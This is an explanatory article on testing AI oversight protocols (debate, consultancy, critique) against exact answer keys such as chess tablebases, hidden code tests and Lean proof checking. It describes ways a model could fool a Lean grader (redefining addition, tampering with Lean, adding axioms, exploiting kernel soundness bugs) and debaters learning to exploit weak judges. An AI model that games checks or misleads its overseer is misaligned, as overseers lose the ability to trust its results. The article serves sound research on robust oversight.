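# Testing oversight of superhuman AI with formal proofs, hidden code tests, forecasts and replications

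## What an oversight test needs, and what solved games supply

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than the people or weaker AI models supervising them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as providing supervision, such as labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures an overseer (or judge) follows to reach a verdict with AI help. In debate, for example, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and the judge picks a winner.

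Such a protocol is hard to test when the overseer cannot check the model's answer independently. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win in a certain chess position, and the overseer, a club player who cannot see how, accepts the claim after going through the protocol. The experimenter cannot find out whether the protocol worked by asking the overseer again, because an overseer whom the model has misled may give the same verdict, with the same confidence, as one whom it has helped. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, call humans "poor proxies" for the truth about a superhuman model's decisions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes the problem as one in which people want a model to compute some function $f$ that they cannot compute themselves, which leaves it unclear both how to train the model and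 how to check that it has learned $f$.

A test therefore needs ground truth, a correct answer established independently of both the overseer and the model being judged. The recorded answer for one item is its label, and a set of tasks with such labels is a testbed. Experts can supply the labels, as in the experiments Bowman and colleagues describe, where non-experts supervise a model and specialists mark the outcome only at the end. The specialists' own evaluation limits that design to the human ceiling, the best performance that human experts reach on the task. To test oversight of a model above that ceiling, an experimenter needs answers that no expert had to work out, which solved games provide.

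### How to solve an endgame backwards

Chess, checkers and Connect Four are finite games for two players, with no chance moves and nothing hidden. Every position in such a game has a definite value under best play by both sides. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), $v(s)$ is +1 if the player to move in position $s$ can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. A game oracle is a program or table that gives this value exactly. (The theory of oversight has another use for the word: in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) an "oracle" stands for human judgement or other outside feedback, whose replies vary at random. A game oracle has no such noise.)

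Games can be solved to different degrees. *Othello is Solved* (2023) distinguishes weakly solved games, for which we know the value of the starting position and a strategy that achieves it, from strongly solved games, for which we know the value of every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved, and the paper reports the same for Othello. A test that uses arbitrary positions, including those that only bad play would produce, needs a strongly solved game. Connect Four is strongly solved. Chess is not solved in either sense, but endgame tablebases give the value of every position with only a few pieces left on the board.

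Programs build a tablebase by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) states the method as a recursion over two growing sets: $W$, the positions where the player to move wins, and $L$, the positions where the player to move loses. For chess, the recursion runs as follows.

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces. King and queen against king gives fewer than 37,200 arrangements, if rotations and mirror images count as one.
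2. Put into $L_0$ every position in which the player to move stands in checkmate.
3. Put into $W_{i+1}$ every position from which at least one move leads into $L_i$. One good move is enough to win.
4. Put into $L_{i+1}$, beside the checkmates, every unfinished position from which all legal moves lead into $W_i$. A player has lost only when there is no way out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither set grows. Every position left over is a draw, because neither side can force mate from it.

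In one example, Black has only a king, on c8, and White has a king and queen. White moves the king to c6, leaving Black two legal moves, to b8 and d8. The queen then mates on b7 or d7, respectively. The position after either of Black's moves belongs to $W_1$, and the position before them belongs to $L_2$. The position before White's king move belongs to $W_3$, since White wins in three half-moves.

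Captures and pawn promotions complicate the order in which tables are built, because they lead to positions with different material. According to *Op1*, the free chess server Lichess's account of its eight-piece tables, an eight-piece ending requires the tables for every seven-piece ending that a capture can produce and every eight-piece ending that a promotion can produce. One ending with four pawns needs 175 supporting tables. Considering only promotions to queens would reduce that to eight, but some positions would get the wrong value because sometimes the only correct promotion is to a lesser piece.

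The finished table gives a result (win, draw or loss) and a distance for each position. Some tables count the moves to checkmate. Others count the moves to the next winning capture or promotion, or to the next winning capture or pawn move. This last count accounts for the rule that a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The largest complete set covers seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, Lichess, 2018) reports that this set contains 423,836,835,667,331 positions, takes up 18.4 terabytes and took five months to compute.

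### Beyond grandmasters, and beyond chess engines

This procedure uses no human knowledge of chess beyond the rules, so it isn't limited by how well people play. In the longest seven-piece win, Black holds out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) works through an eight-piece position in which White wins by moving the king down the board to f2, which takes 129 moves, and then back the same way. White makes the decisive gain of a bishop after 273 perfect moves. People have been slow to solve even famous positions. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that held the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the table now shows it immediately.

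Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured the gap on a large scale. They took positions with at most six pieces from recorded games and used a tablebase to identify blunders, defined as moves that worsened the player's result under best play. After excluding lost positions, where no blunder is possible, they had 880,000 decisions from games between the world's strongest players. Even grandmasters blundered at a noticeable rate. The researchers fitted a simple model in which a player is more likely to choose any given sound move than any given blunder by a constant factor. The best fit was about 100 for grandmasters and about 15 for online amateurs, most of whom were playing very fast games. In a position where nine in ten legal moves are blunders, those factors imply that a grandmaster would blunder about 8 percent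 of the time and an amateur about 38 percent.

A chess engine, a program that searches ahead from the current position and estimates who stands better, is unsuitable as an answer key. Engines have long outplayed every human, and they handle positions with any number of pieces. But playing strength is measured over whole games, and an answer key has to be right on the single item in front of the judge. Anderson and colleagues rejected engines because an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, and no clear rule turns those scores into a list of errors.

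Strong chess engines can misjudge positions whose outcome is known. In a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black could force mate in 370 moves. ChessBase tried a strong engine on it, with access to six-piece endgame tables. After a minute the engine picked the only winning move, but it rated Black as no more than slightly better. An experimenter who used that engine to mark answers to "Is Black winning?" would have marked the correct answer wrong. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5 percent of which followed a single other move.

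Fluri and colleagues found that the same engine evaluates equivalent positions inconsistently. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change who is winning, and compared the evaluations on Leela's scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

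A solved game lets researchers measure how far strong play falls short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained agents by the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess by playing against itself, and checked every move with an exact solver. The standard agent made at least one mistake in each of 60 games of Connect Four. It chose an optimal move 78.5 percent of the time in those games, and in 33 of 56 positions that arose from random play. A bigger training run might have done better, but the researchers would have needed the solver to confirm it.

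### Nine properties of a game oracle

Nine properties make a game oracle convenient for experimenters, and other kinds of answer key may have or lack each one.

| Property | What it requires | The seven-piece tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Every recorded answer is right, with no margin of error. | Win, draw and loss follow from the rules by exhaustive computation. |
| Coverage | The key has an answer for every item that an experimenter might choose. | Complete up to seven pieces. Most of chess lies outside it. |
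| Speed | The answer arrives soon enough to score a trial while it runs. | An answer takes a table lookup, with no search. |
| Low cost | One more label costs next to nothing. | The five months of computing are a single expense, and anyone may query the result free of charge. |
| Fresh supply | New items, which the model has not met before, do not run out. | Nobody has ever played or discussed more than a sliver of the 424 trillion positions. |
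| Difficulty scale | The experimenter can rank items from easy to hard and so choose how far to exceed the overseer. | The number of pieces, the length of the win and the share of moves that are blunders all serve as scales. |
| Step-level truth | The key grades each step of a solution as well as its result. | The values before and after a move reveal whether that move gave anything away. |
| Independence | The model under judgement had no part in making the key. | A program that contains only the rules produces the table. |
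| Fidelity | What the key grades is what people want from the task. | A player wants the best result under the rules, and the table grades exactly that. |

The tablebase fully meets the requirements of speed, low cost and independence. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* uses chess tables generated by a program written from scratch, so that the oracle "shares no code and no data" with the network it checks. The tables are exact for the rules that the program encodes, which may differ slightly from tournament rules. Tables normally leave out castling, and a table that ignores the fifty-move rule lists some positions as won that a player could claim as drawn.

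The chess tables have an obvious gap in coverage. A game starts with 32 pieces, and Lichess does not expect full tables for even eight pieces soon. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. The tables that Lichess put online in 2025 hold 1.3 percent of these eight-piece positions in 63 tebibytes, but because of the pawn structure chosen, they include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice.

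The tables are public, so even with fresh positions the experimenter has to stop a model with internet access from looking up the answers. Training can also cause contamination, meaning that the model has had prior access to the answers. Kong and colleagues measured the effects by giving one version of their agent extra training on the solver's own moves in Chomp, a game in which players take turns to bite pieces off a rectangular board. On a board of 10 by 11 squares, the agent's agreement with the solver in its own games rose from 47 percent to 100 percent, which on its own would have suggested perfect play. On positions from random play, the agent agreed with the solver in only 29 out of 35.

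Anderson and colleagues found that the share of legal moves that are blunders is a consistent guide to a position's difficulty. In the amateur games, a 0.2 increase in that share raised the error rate by more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it, and 600 points is a very large gap between players. The measure works on average but can fail for single positions. In a few common endings, the stronger players erred more often than the weaker ones.

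In chess, the experimenter can use the table to check each move, but not the reasons a model gives a judge, such as that the black king is too far from the pawn. The experimenter can grade an argument only where it commits the model to a claim about the value of some position. For a win like the 273-move king march, there may be no explanation that a human judge could follow.

Fidelity is complete because the rules of chess are the whole task, but this also makes the tablebase a poor model of other tasks. Chess has no client whose wishes the rules might fail to capture, no missing evidence and no dispute about what counts as success. Much of the work that people want to oversee consists of what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". The paper argues that better judges and review procedures will probably not suffice for these tasks, since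 human judgement is itself limited. Splitting a fuzzy task into smaller ones helps less than it might, because the parts also require judgement. A protocol that does well on chess endings has passed an exact test, but that result may not transfer to fuzzy tasks.

### Formal, hidden and delayed truth

Four domains lie between solved games and open-ended work. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects every step of a formal proof, even of a conjecture that no human has settled. In programming, a hidden test suite runs code on cases that the code's author, human or AI, cannot see. In forecasting, each question gets an official resolution once the outcome is known. In the empirical sciences, a replication tests an earlier finding on new data, which gives grounds to keep or discard it.

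These domains differ in where the correct answer can be found while the overseer is deciding. Formal truth follows from stated rules, and anyone with a computer can establish it again. Tablebases and Lean both supply it, but some results take much more work to check than others. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives the easy case, in which a model proves that a logical formula can be satisfied by presenting a setting of true and false values, and the human substitutes them to check. The claim that White wins a chess position generally has no such short proof, because White must have an answer to every defence, which is why tablebases are so large. A Lean proof is closer to the easy case, because once someone has found it, the kernel can check it line by line.

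Hidden truth already exists at the time of the test, and the experimenter keeps it from both the overseer and the model. It is useful only while it stays secret, because a program can pass leaked test cases without solving the problem. Delayed truth, such as the result of next year's election, does not exist yet, so it cannot leak, but the experimenter has to wait for it. Fluri and colleagues could not score the accuracy of GPT-4's forecasts before the events took place, so they looked for contradictions among the forecasts instead. The result of a scientific replication is delayed truth until someone runs the replication. Afterwards, an experimenter can use it as hidden truth, provided that neither the overseer nor the model has seen the result.

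## Running an oversight experiment with the answers held back

In an oversight experiment, the experimenter has an answer key but hides it from the judge. The design goes back to sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then supervise the model without consulting the experts, or anything the experts have written, until the final marking. They have to decide for themselves whether to trust the model, as everyone will have to with a model that no expert can check.

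Bowman and colleagues first tested the idea in 2022, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came largely from practice exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other tested understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read them. Participants could question an unreliable AI assistant in any way they liked. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The trial was small, with 100 questions and four participants counted for each task.

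Bowman and colleagues also left out the experts, because both question sets already had answer keys. They treated this as a simplification for early experiments, but experiments on tasks beyond human ability have to leave experts out.

### The procedure

With labels in place of experts, an experiment has five steps.

1. Choose items that the judge often gets wrong alone and that the strong model gets right more often.
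2. Seal the labels, so that neither the judge nor the models advising the judge can see them.
3. Measure the judge alone and the strong model alone on the same items.
4. Run each protocol on those items and record the judge's verdicts.
5. Open the labels and score every verdict against them.

The chosen items can be too easy for one of the judges. In the 2022 trial, one of the five people assigned to the exam questions scored 84 percent unaided, against 57 percent for the other four, and also beat the model. The same happened with one person assigned to the stories, and the researchers excluded both people's data. The strong model must also make some mistakes, because otherwise a judge who accepts all its answers will look perfect.

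When the labels are sealed, the judge cannot use the proof checker or the tests, even though they would settle the matter. A judge with access to them would not need a debate, and the experiment would measure only the checker. Oversight protocols are meant for tasks that no program can check, such as assessing a research plan, and the proof or program stands in for those tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses code and logic problems for this reason. The problems are hard enough that weak judges often fail, and the researchers can still audit each verdict.

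The advisers can also leak the answers. If a debater can run the hidden tests and report which one failed, the judge may in effect read the correct answer in the transcript. Forecasting questions have no answer to hide until the outcome is known.

An experimenter can measure the judge alone by having it solve the problem from scratch or by having it mark someone else's answer without help. The models that Elasky and colleagues used as debaters solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems, but reached 76 to 91 percent accuracy when they only had to mark an answer. A protocol that ends in a verdict on a given answer needs the judge's unaided marking accuracy as its baseline. Elasky and colleagues also kept the proposed answers the same across protocols, so that any difference in score came from what the judge had read, not from differences in the answers.

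### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Some versions let the judge ask questions. The experimenter may assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends a wrong one about half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

In the usual form of debate, the experimenter assigns a true answer to one model and a false answer to another, and each tries to persuade the judge. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute. The debaters may take turns or speak simultaneously, in which case neither sees the other's statement for that round before making its own.

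Critique needs only one adviser, which reads an answer and points out flaws for the judge to consider. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early success from 2022, in which evaluators who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided. Critics can also report flaws that are not there.

Elasky and colleagues tested a hybrid method called proposer-critic debate. The proposer gives an answer and argues for it. The critic examines the answer and decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend a position it believes is false. The judge then rules on the answer.

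The choice of baseline affects how impressive a result looks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to the common practice of comparing debate with consultancy in which the consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend. They argue that if debate wins, the experimenter has learned only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

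### Two measures of success

A natural way to score a protocol is to ask how far it moves the judge towards the strong model. If $A$ stands for accuracy on the same items, the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{judge with protocol}} - A_{\text{judge alone}}}{A_{\text{strong model alone}} - A_{\text{judge alone}}}.$$

Suppose the judge alone is right on 60 percent of items, the strong model alone on 90 percent, and the judge with debate on 75 percent. Debate has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the judge and the model, so the PGR is 0.5. A protocol that makes no difference scores 0, and one that misleads the judge scores below 0. The score can exceed 1 when the judge contributes something the model lacks, as the participants in the 2022 trial did.

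The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the strong model were right only 64 percent of the time, a gain of 3 points would close three quarters of the gap, and a few lucky verdicts could produce that gain.

PGR, like every measure based on the judge's accuracy, also has a more basic fault, which is that a judge who exercises no oversight can score well. In the example above, a judge who accepted whatever the strong model said would score 90 percent and recover the whole gap. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this protocol OpenTrust. It does well because current models mostly tell the truth. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. But the same judge would follow a dishonest model just as readily.

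Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives to that answer afterwards. In the other run the model argues for the false answer, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then

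$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the score is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. Simultaneous debate between identical models is a special case, because the judge reads the same transcript in both runs. If the judge ends such a debate by giving the truth a probability of 0.75 and the falsehood 0.25, the score is $\log 0.75 - \log 0.25 = \log 3 \approx 1.10$.

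Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the models arguing before it had a calculator that the judge lacked. They used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values and has a maximum of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24. Four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and four variants of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. When the judge read a single argument and could not ask questions, the score was 1.23, so being able to question the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was small, and the researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration. The measure also depends on models lying competently when told to.

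### A weaker model judges code without the tests

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on one of the four domains, code graded by hidden tests, using 976 programming-contest problems. They also included 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and must reproduce a hidden grid exactly. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, but not the tests or the grid.

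They scored the judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy because a judge who approves every answer can have high accuracy when most answers are correct. For approved answers, the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of approved answers that were correct and recall $R$ is the share of all correct answers that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for rejected answers. The strongest code model solves 73.7 percent of the problems, so a judge who approved all its answers would be about 74 percent accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

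| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain of debate over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
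| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarizing it. In a sample of transcripts where gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 82 percent of cases under consultancy but only 31 percent under debate. Qwen3.5-35B did so almost every time under both.

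The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. Leaving out all later speeches changed only 1 to 6 percent of the verdicts in the successful pairings. The result is therefore better evidence for critique than for prolonged debate, and critique also takes less compute.

On code, debate clearly helped in only one of three pairings, and about half of that gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and to construct its own check. With those passages removed, the judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers tested only five pairings in all and call their explanation a hypothesis.

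The performance gap recovered (PGR) can be calculated from their reruns, using macro-F1 in place of accuracy. Marking answers without help, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.661 and the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801. The smaller model scored 0.692 with consultancy, recovering 22 percent of the gap, and 0.833 with debate, recovering 123 percent. Under the simpler prompt, the two unaided scores were 0.746 and 0.788. Consultancy then scored 0.774, recovering 67 percent of the gap, and debate scored 0.847, recovering about 240 percent. Debate's PGR nearly doubled even though its score hardly changed, because the gap between the unaided scores shrank by more than two thirds. A report of PGR should therefore always give the three scores used to calculate it.

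### Human judges gained, and most model judges did not

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each arguing for one statement in three short turns. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

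The human experiments produced 507 judgements across five conditions. People who answered the same question before and after reading a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent accuracy (p = 0.028). Accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change. Consultancy still made people more confident, which an experimenter without the correct answers might have mistaken for success. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its 16-point gain may reflect an unlucky start, but its final accuracy was still nearly 9 points higher than the consultancy group's.

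Combining several judges' answers raised accuracy further. When each judge's vote was weighted by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before reading the debate to 65.3 percent after. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a fall just short of statistical significance, and did about as badly with consultancy. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

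To imitate the human groups, the researchers also assigned beliefs to the models, instructing them to answer from that viewpoint but revise it if they met strong reasons to. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions. The labels are also less reliable than those from hidden tests, because no domain expert verified the statements.

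The titles of the two 2026 studies conflict on whether debate helps weak AI judges. Elasky and colleagues found failures on code and logic, and Carro and colleagues suggest that their own results extend those failures to factual claims. This does not explain the three successful pairings, but several differences might.

In proposer-critic debate, a critic that finds the answer correct can agree with it, so the judge learns something just from whether the critic agrees. When the experimenter assigns the sides, one of two equally able debaters always defends a false answer. The judge then learns nothing from their disagreement and can only rely on the quality of their arguments. Elasky and colleagues warn that their conditions for success do not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

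The tasks also differ, since a judge can trace a program on a sample input but cannot derive the history of American aviation policy from two short speeches. Most of the commercial models in the second study scored 84 to 93 percent from prior knowledge, before they read anything, so these items fail the first step of the procedure. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their judges had little room to improve.

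The results for small models fit neither account well. The open models in the second study were far weaker than the debaters and had room to improve, yet none improved significantly. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on code either. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Human judges don't fit that idea well, because they improved despite presumably being the furthest below. Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, so it is unknown whether people would benefit from the same debates about code.

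Both studies used existing models without training them to debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. None of the experiments described above asked a judge to rule on a proof checked by Lean, a forecast that later resolved or a finding that someone had tried to replicate. The arithmetic problems come closest to formal proofs, but their labels are final numbers.

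### Right verdicts reached for wrong reasons

All these scores count a verdict as a success if it matches the label, whatever the judge's reasons. Suppose a program fails on empty input, and a critic persuades the judge to reject it by falsely claiming that a loop never ends. The label is "incorrect", so the experimenter records a success for the critic. The same false complaint would work just as well against a correct program. If such cases are common, the protocol's score depends on the mix of items in the test, and may drop on harder items where the judge is less able to notice a false complaint.

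Recchia and colleagues built their datasets to expose this. They collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and specialists marked the errors in the flawed ones. For 648 programming problems, they also had GPT-4 write one argument that the program was correct and one that it was not, so exactly one argument in each pair reached the right verdict. Human annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments with the right verdict, such as logical inconsistencies or false statements about the code. A judge who followed those 648 arguments would have got every verdict right while accepting bad reasoning about half the time.

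For the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested newer models on these arguments. The best F1 score for judging whether an argument reached the right verdict was 0.970. The best model identified the flaw in 77 percent of arguments that reached the wrong verdict and 40 percent of those that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The human baseline was lower, at 26 percent, which suggests that experts often describe the same flaw differently or notice different ones. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds some error.

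An experimenter can guard against such false successes by asking the judge to name the error and comparing the answer with a specialist's note. Labels in the four domains often do not identify the mistake in the reasoning. A failed test shows only that a program is wrong, and an election result shows only that a forecast missed. The experiment therefore needs specialists again to write the notes, and they can only annotate errors they can find.

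## Using Lean to check proofs

Lean can find the first step in a formal proof that does not follow, without help from a specialist. Its users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems. The lines below state a theorem in Lean and leave out its proof.

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The first line contains the theorem's name and its statement, which is that $a + b = b + a$ for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof.

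Every expression in Lean has a type, and the number 3 can have the type `Nat`. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type, so proving a theorem means writing a term of that type. Here, the term is a function that takes any two natural numbers and returns a proof that their order does not affect their sum. Lean already has such a function, `Nat.add_comm`, so replacing `sorry` with `exact Nat.add_comm a b` completes the proof. Writing `exact Nat.add_comm b a` would fail, because that term proves $b + a = a + b$, which Lean does not treat as the same statement as $a + b = b + a$.

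The kernel works out the type of the finished term and compares it with the statement. People rarely write long terms by hand. Instead, they use tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a proof in progress as a list of open goals, each with its own assumptions. A tactic may solve a goal, split it into cases or replace it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Tactics don't have to be free of bugs, and an AI model can pick them by guesswork, because the kernel still checks the resulting term. The release notes for Lean version 4.33.0 (2026) show a feature that suggests tactics for an unfinished proof, with this same equation as the example.

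*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures with `sorry` in place of a proof. A solution counts as correct only if the kernel accepts it with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows mathematicians to treat related objects as equal, as when they count hours around a clock.
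- `Classical.choice` selects an element from any type that has one. With the other two, it yields the usual rule that every statement is either true or false.

A proof that contains `sorry` depends on the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. Listing the axioms a theorem uses therefore reveals an unfinished proof.

### Grading a proof from a model that may cheat

A proof can pass Lean's kernel without proving the intended statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid under that definition, because 1 × 0 is 0. The file also passes Lean's ordinary build, a check of the axioms it uses, and lean4checker, the developers' tool for running a compiled proof through the kernel again. Lean still prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". To catch this trick, a grader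 must compare what the model proved with what the experimenter asked for.

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a set-up that makes this comparison. The benchmark contains 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and a model can resolve each one by proving either the statement or its negation. The model can run commands on the machine where it works, so it could try to tamper with Lean. Adamczewski therefore divides each attempt among three containers (isolated computing environments) that have no network access. The model writes its proof in the first, the second compiles the proof with a clean copy of Lean, and the third grades the compiled file with a program called SafeVerify.

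| What a model might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Altering Mathlib, Lean or the statement file | Only the text of the proof leaves the model's container. |
| Hiding a program in the proof that runs during compilation | Compilation happens in a separate container from grading. |
| Proving an easier theorem | SafeVerify requires the same name and exactly the same type as in the experimenter's own copy. |
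| Redefining a term used in the conjecture | Every definition must match the original, except where the experimenter left a `sorry` to fill in. |
| Adding a convenient axiom or leaving a `sorry` | SafeVerify accepts only the three standard axioms. |
| Inserting a result that the kernel never checked | SafeVerify runs every part of the submission through a fresh kernel. |

The list of permitted axioms also rules out proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. The kernel does not check that calculation, so the tactic adds an axiom of its own. Rute's trick would fail the comparison of types, because the plus sign in the submission would refer to a different operation.

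The experimenter still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers. Adamczewski tested part of this by regrading all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, an independent tool for the same job. SafeVerify had accepted 147 proofs and Comparator accepted 144, but the tools disagreed about seven conjectures. Comparator did not confirm the submissions for five of them, whose Lean versions had what Adamczewski calls "an unusual defect". For the other two, it accepted proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

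The two rejected proofs show why experimenters should record the reason for each rejection. A proof that exhausts the checker's memory may be correct, and labelling it "wrong" would then penalize a judge who correctly approved it.

### Bugs in the kernel

Comparing SafeVerify with Comparator may not reveal faults in the kernel, because a single kernel bug can make both accept an invalid proof. The most serious bugs are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of `False`. No genuine proof of `False` exists, and every other statement follows from it. *Formal Conjectures* mentions one such exploit that the developers have since fixed, and people found several more in the summer of 2026, often with the help of AI.

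Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1, an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was more serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. The kernel had failed to check the types of some parameters in nested data types. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, the exploit worked even through Comparator. An independently written kernel called nanoda did not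 have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Version 4.33.0 fixed another bug that affected Comparator, and version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with more repairs. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 describe a bug in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. After confirming that $x$ equals $y$ and $y$ equals $z$, the kernel treated $x$ as equal to $z$, even where its direct test would have failed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent produced two working exploits. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug from the same release, in how the kernel decides whether a term is a proposition. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have that bug. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September,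 adversarial testing by AI found three soundness issues.

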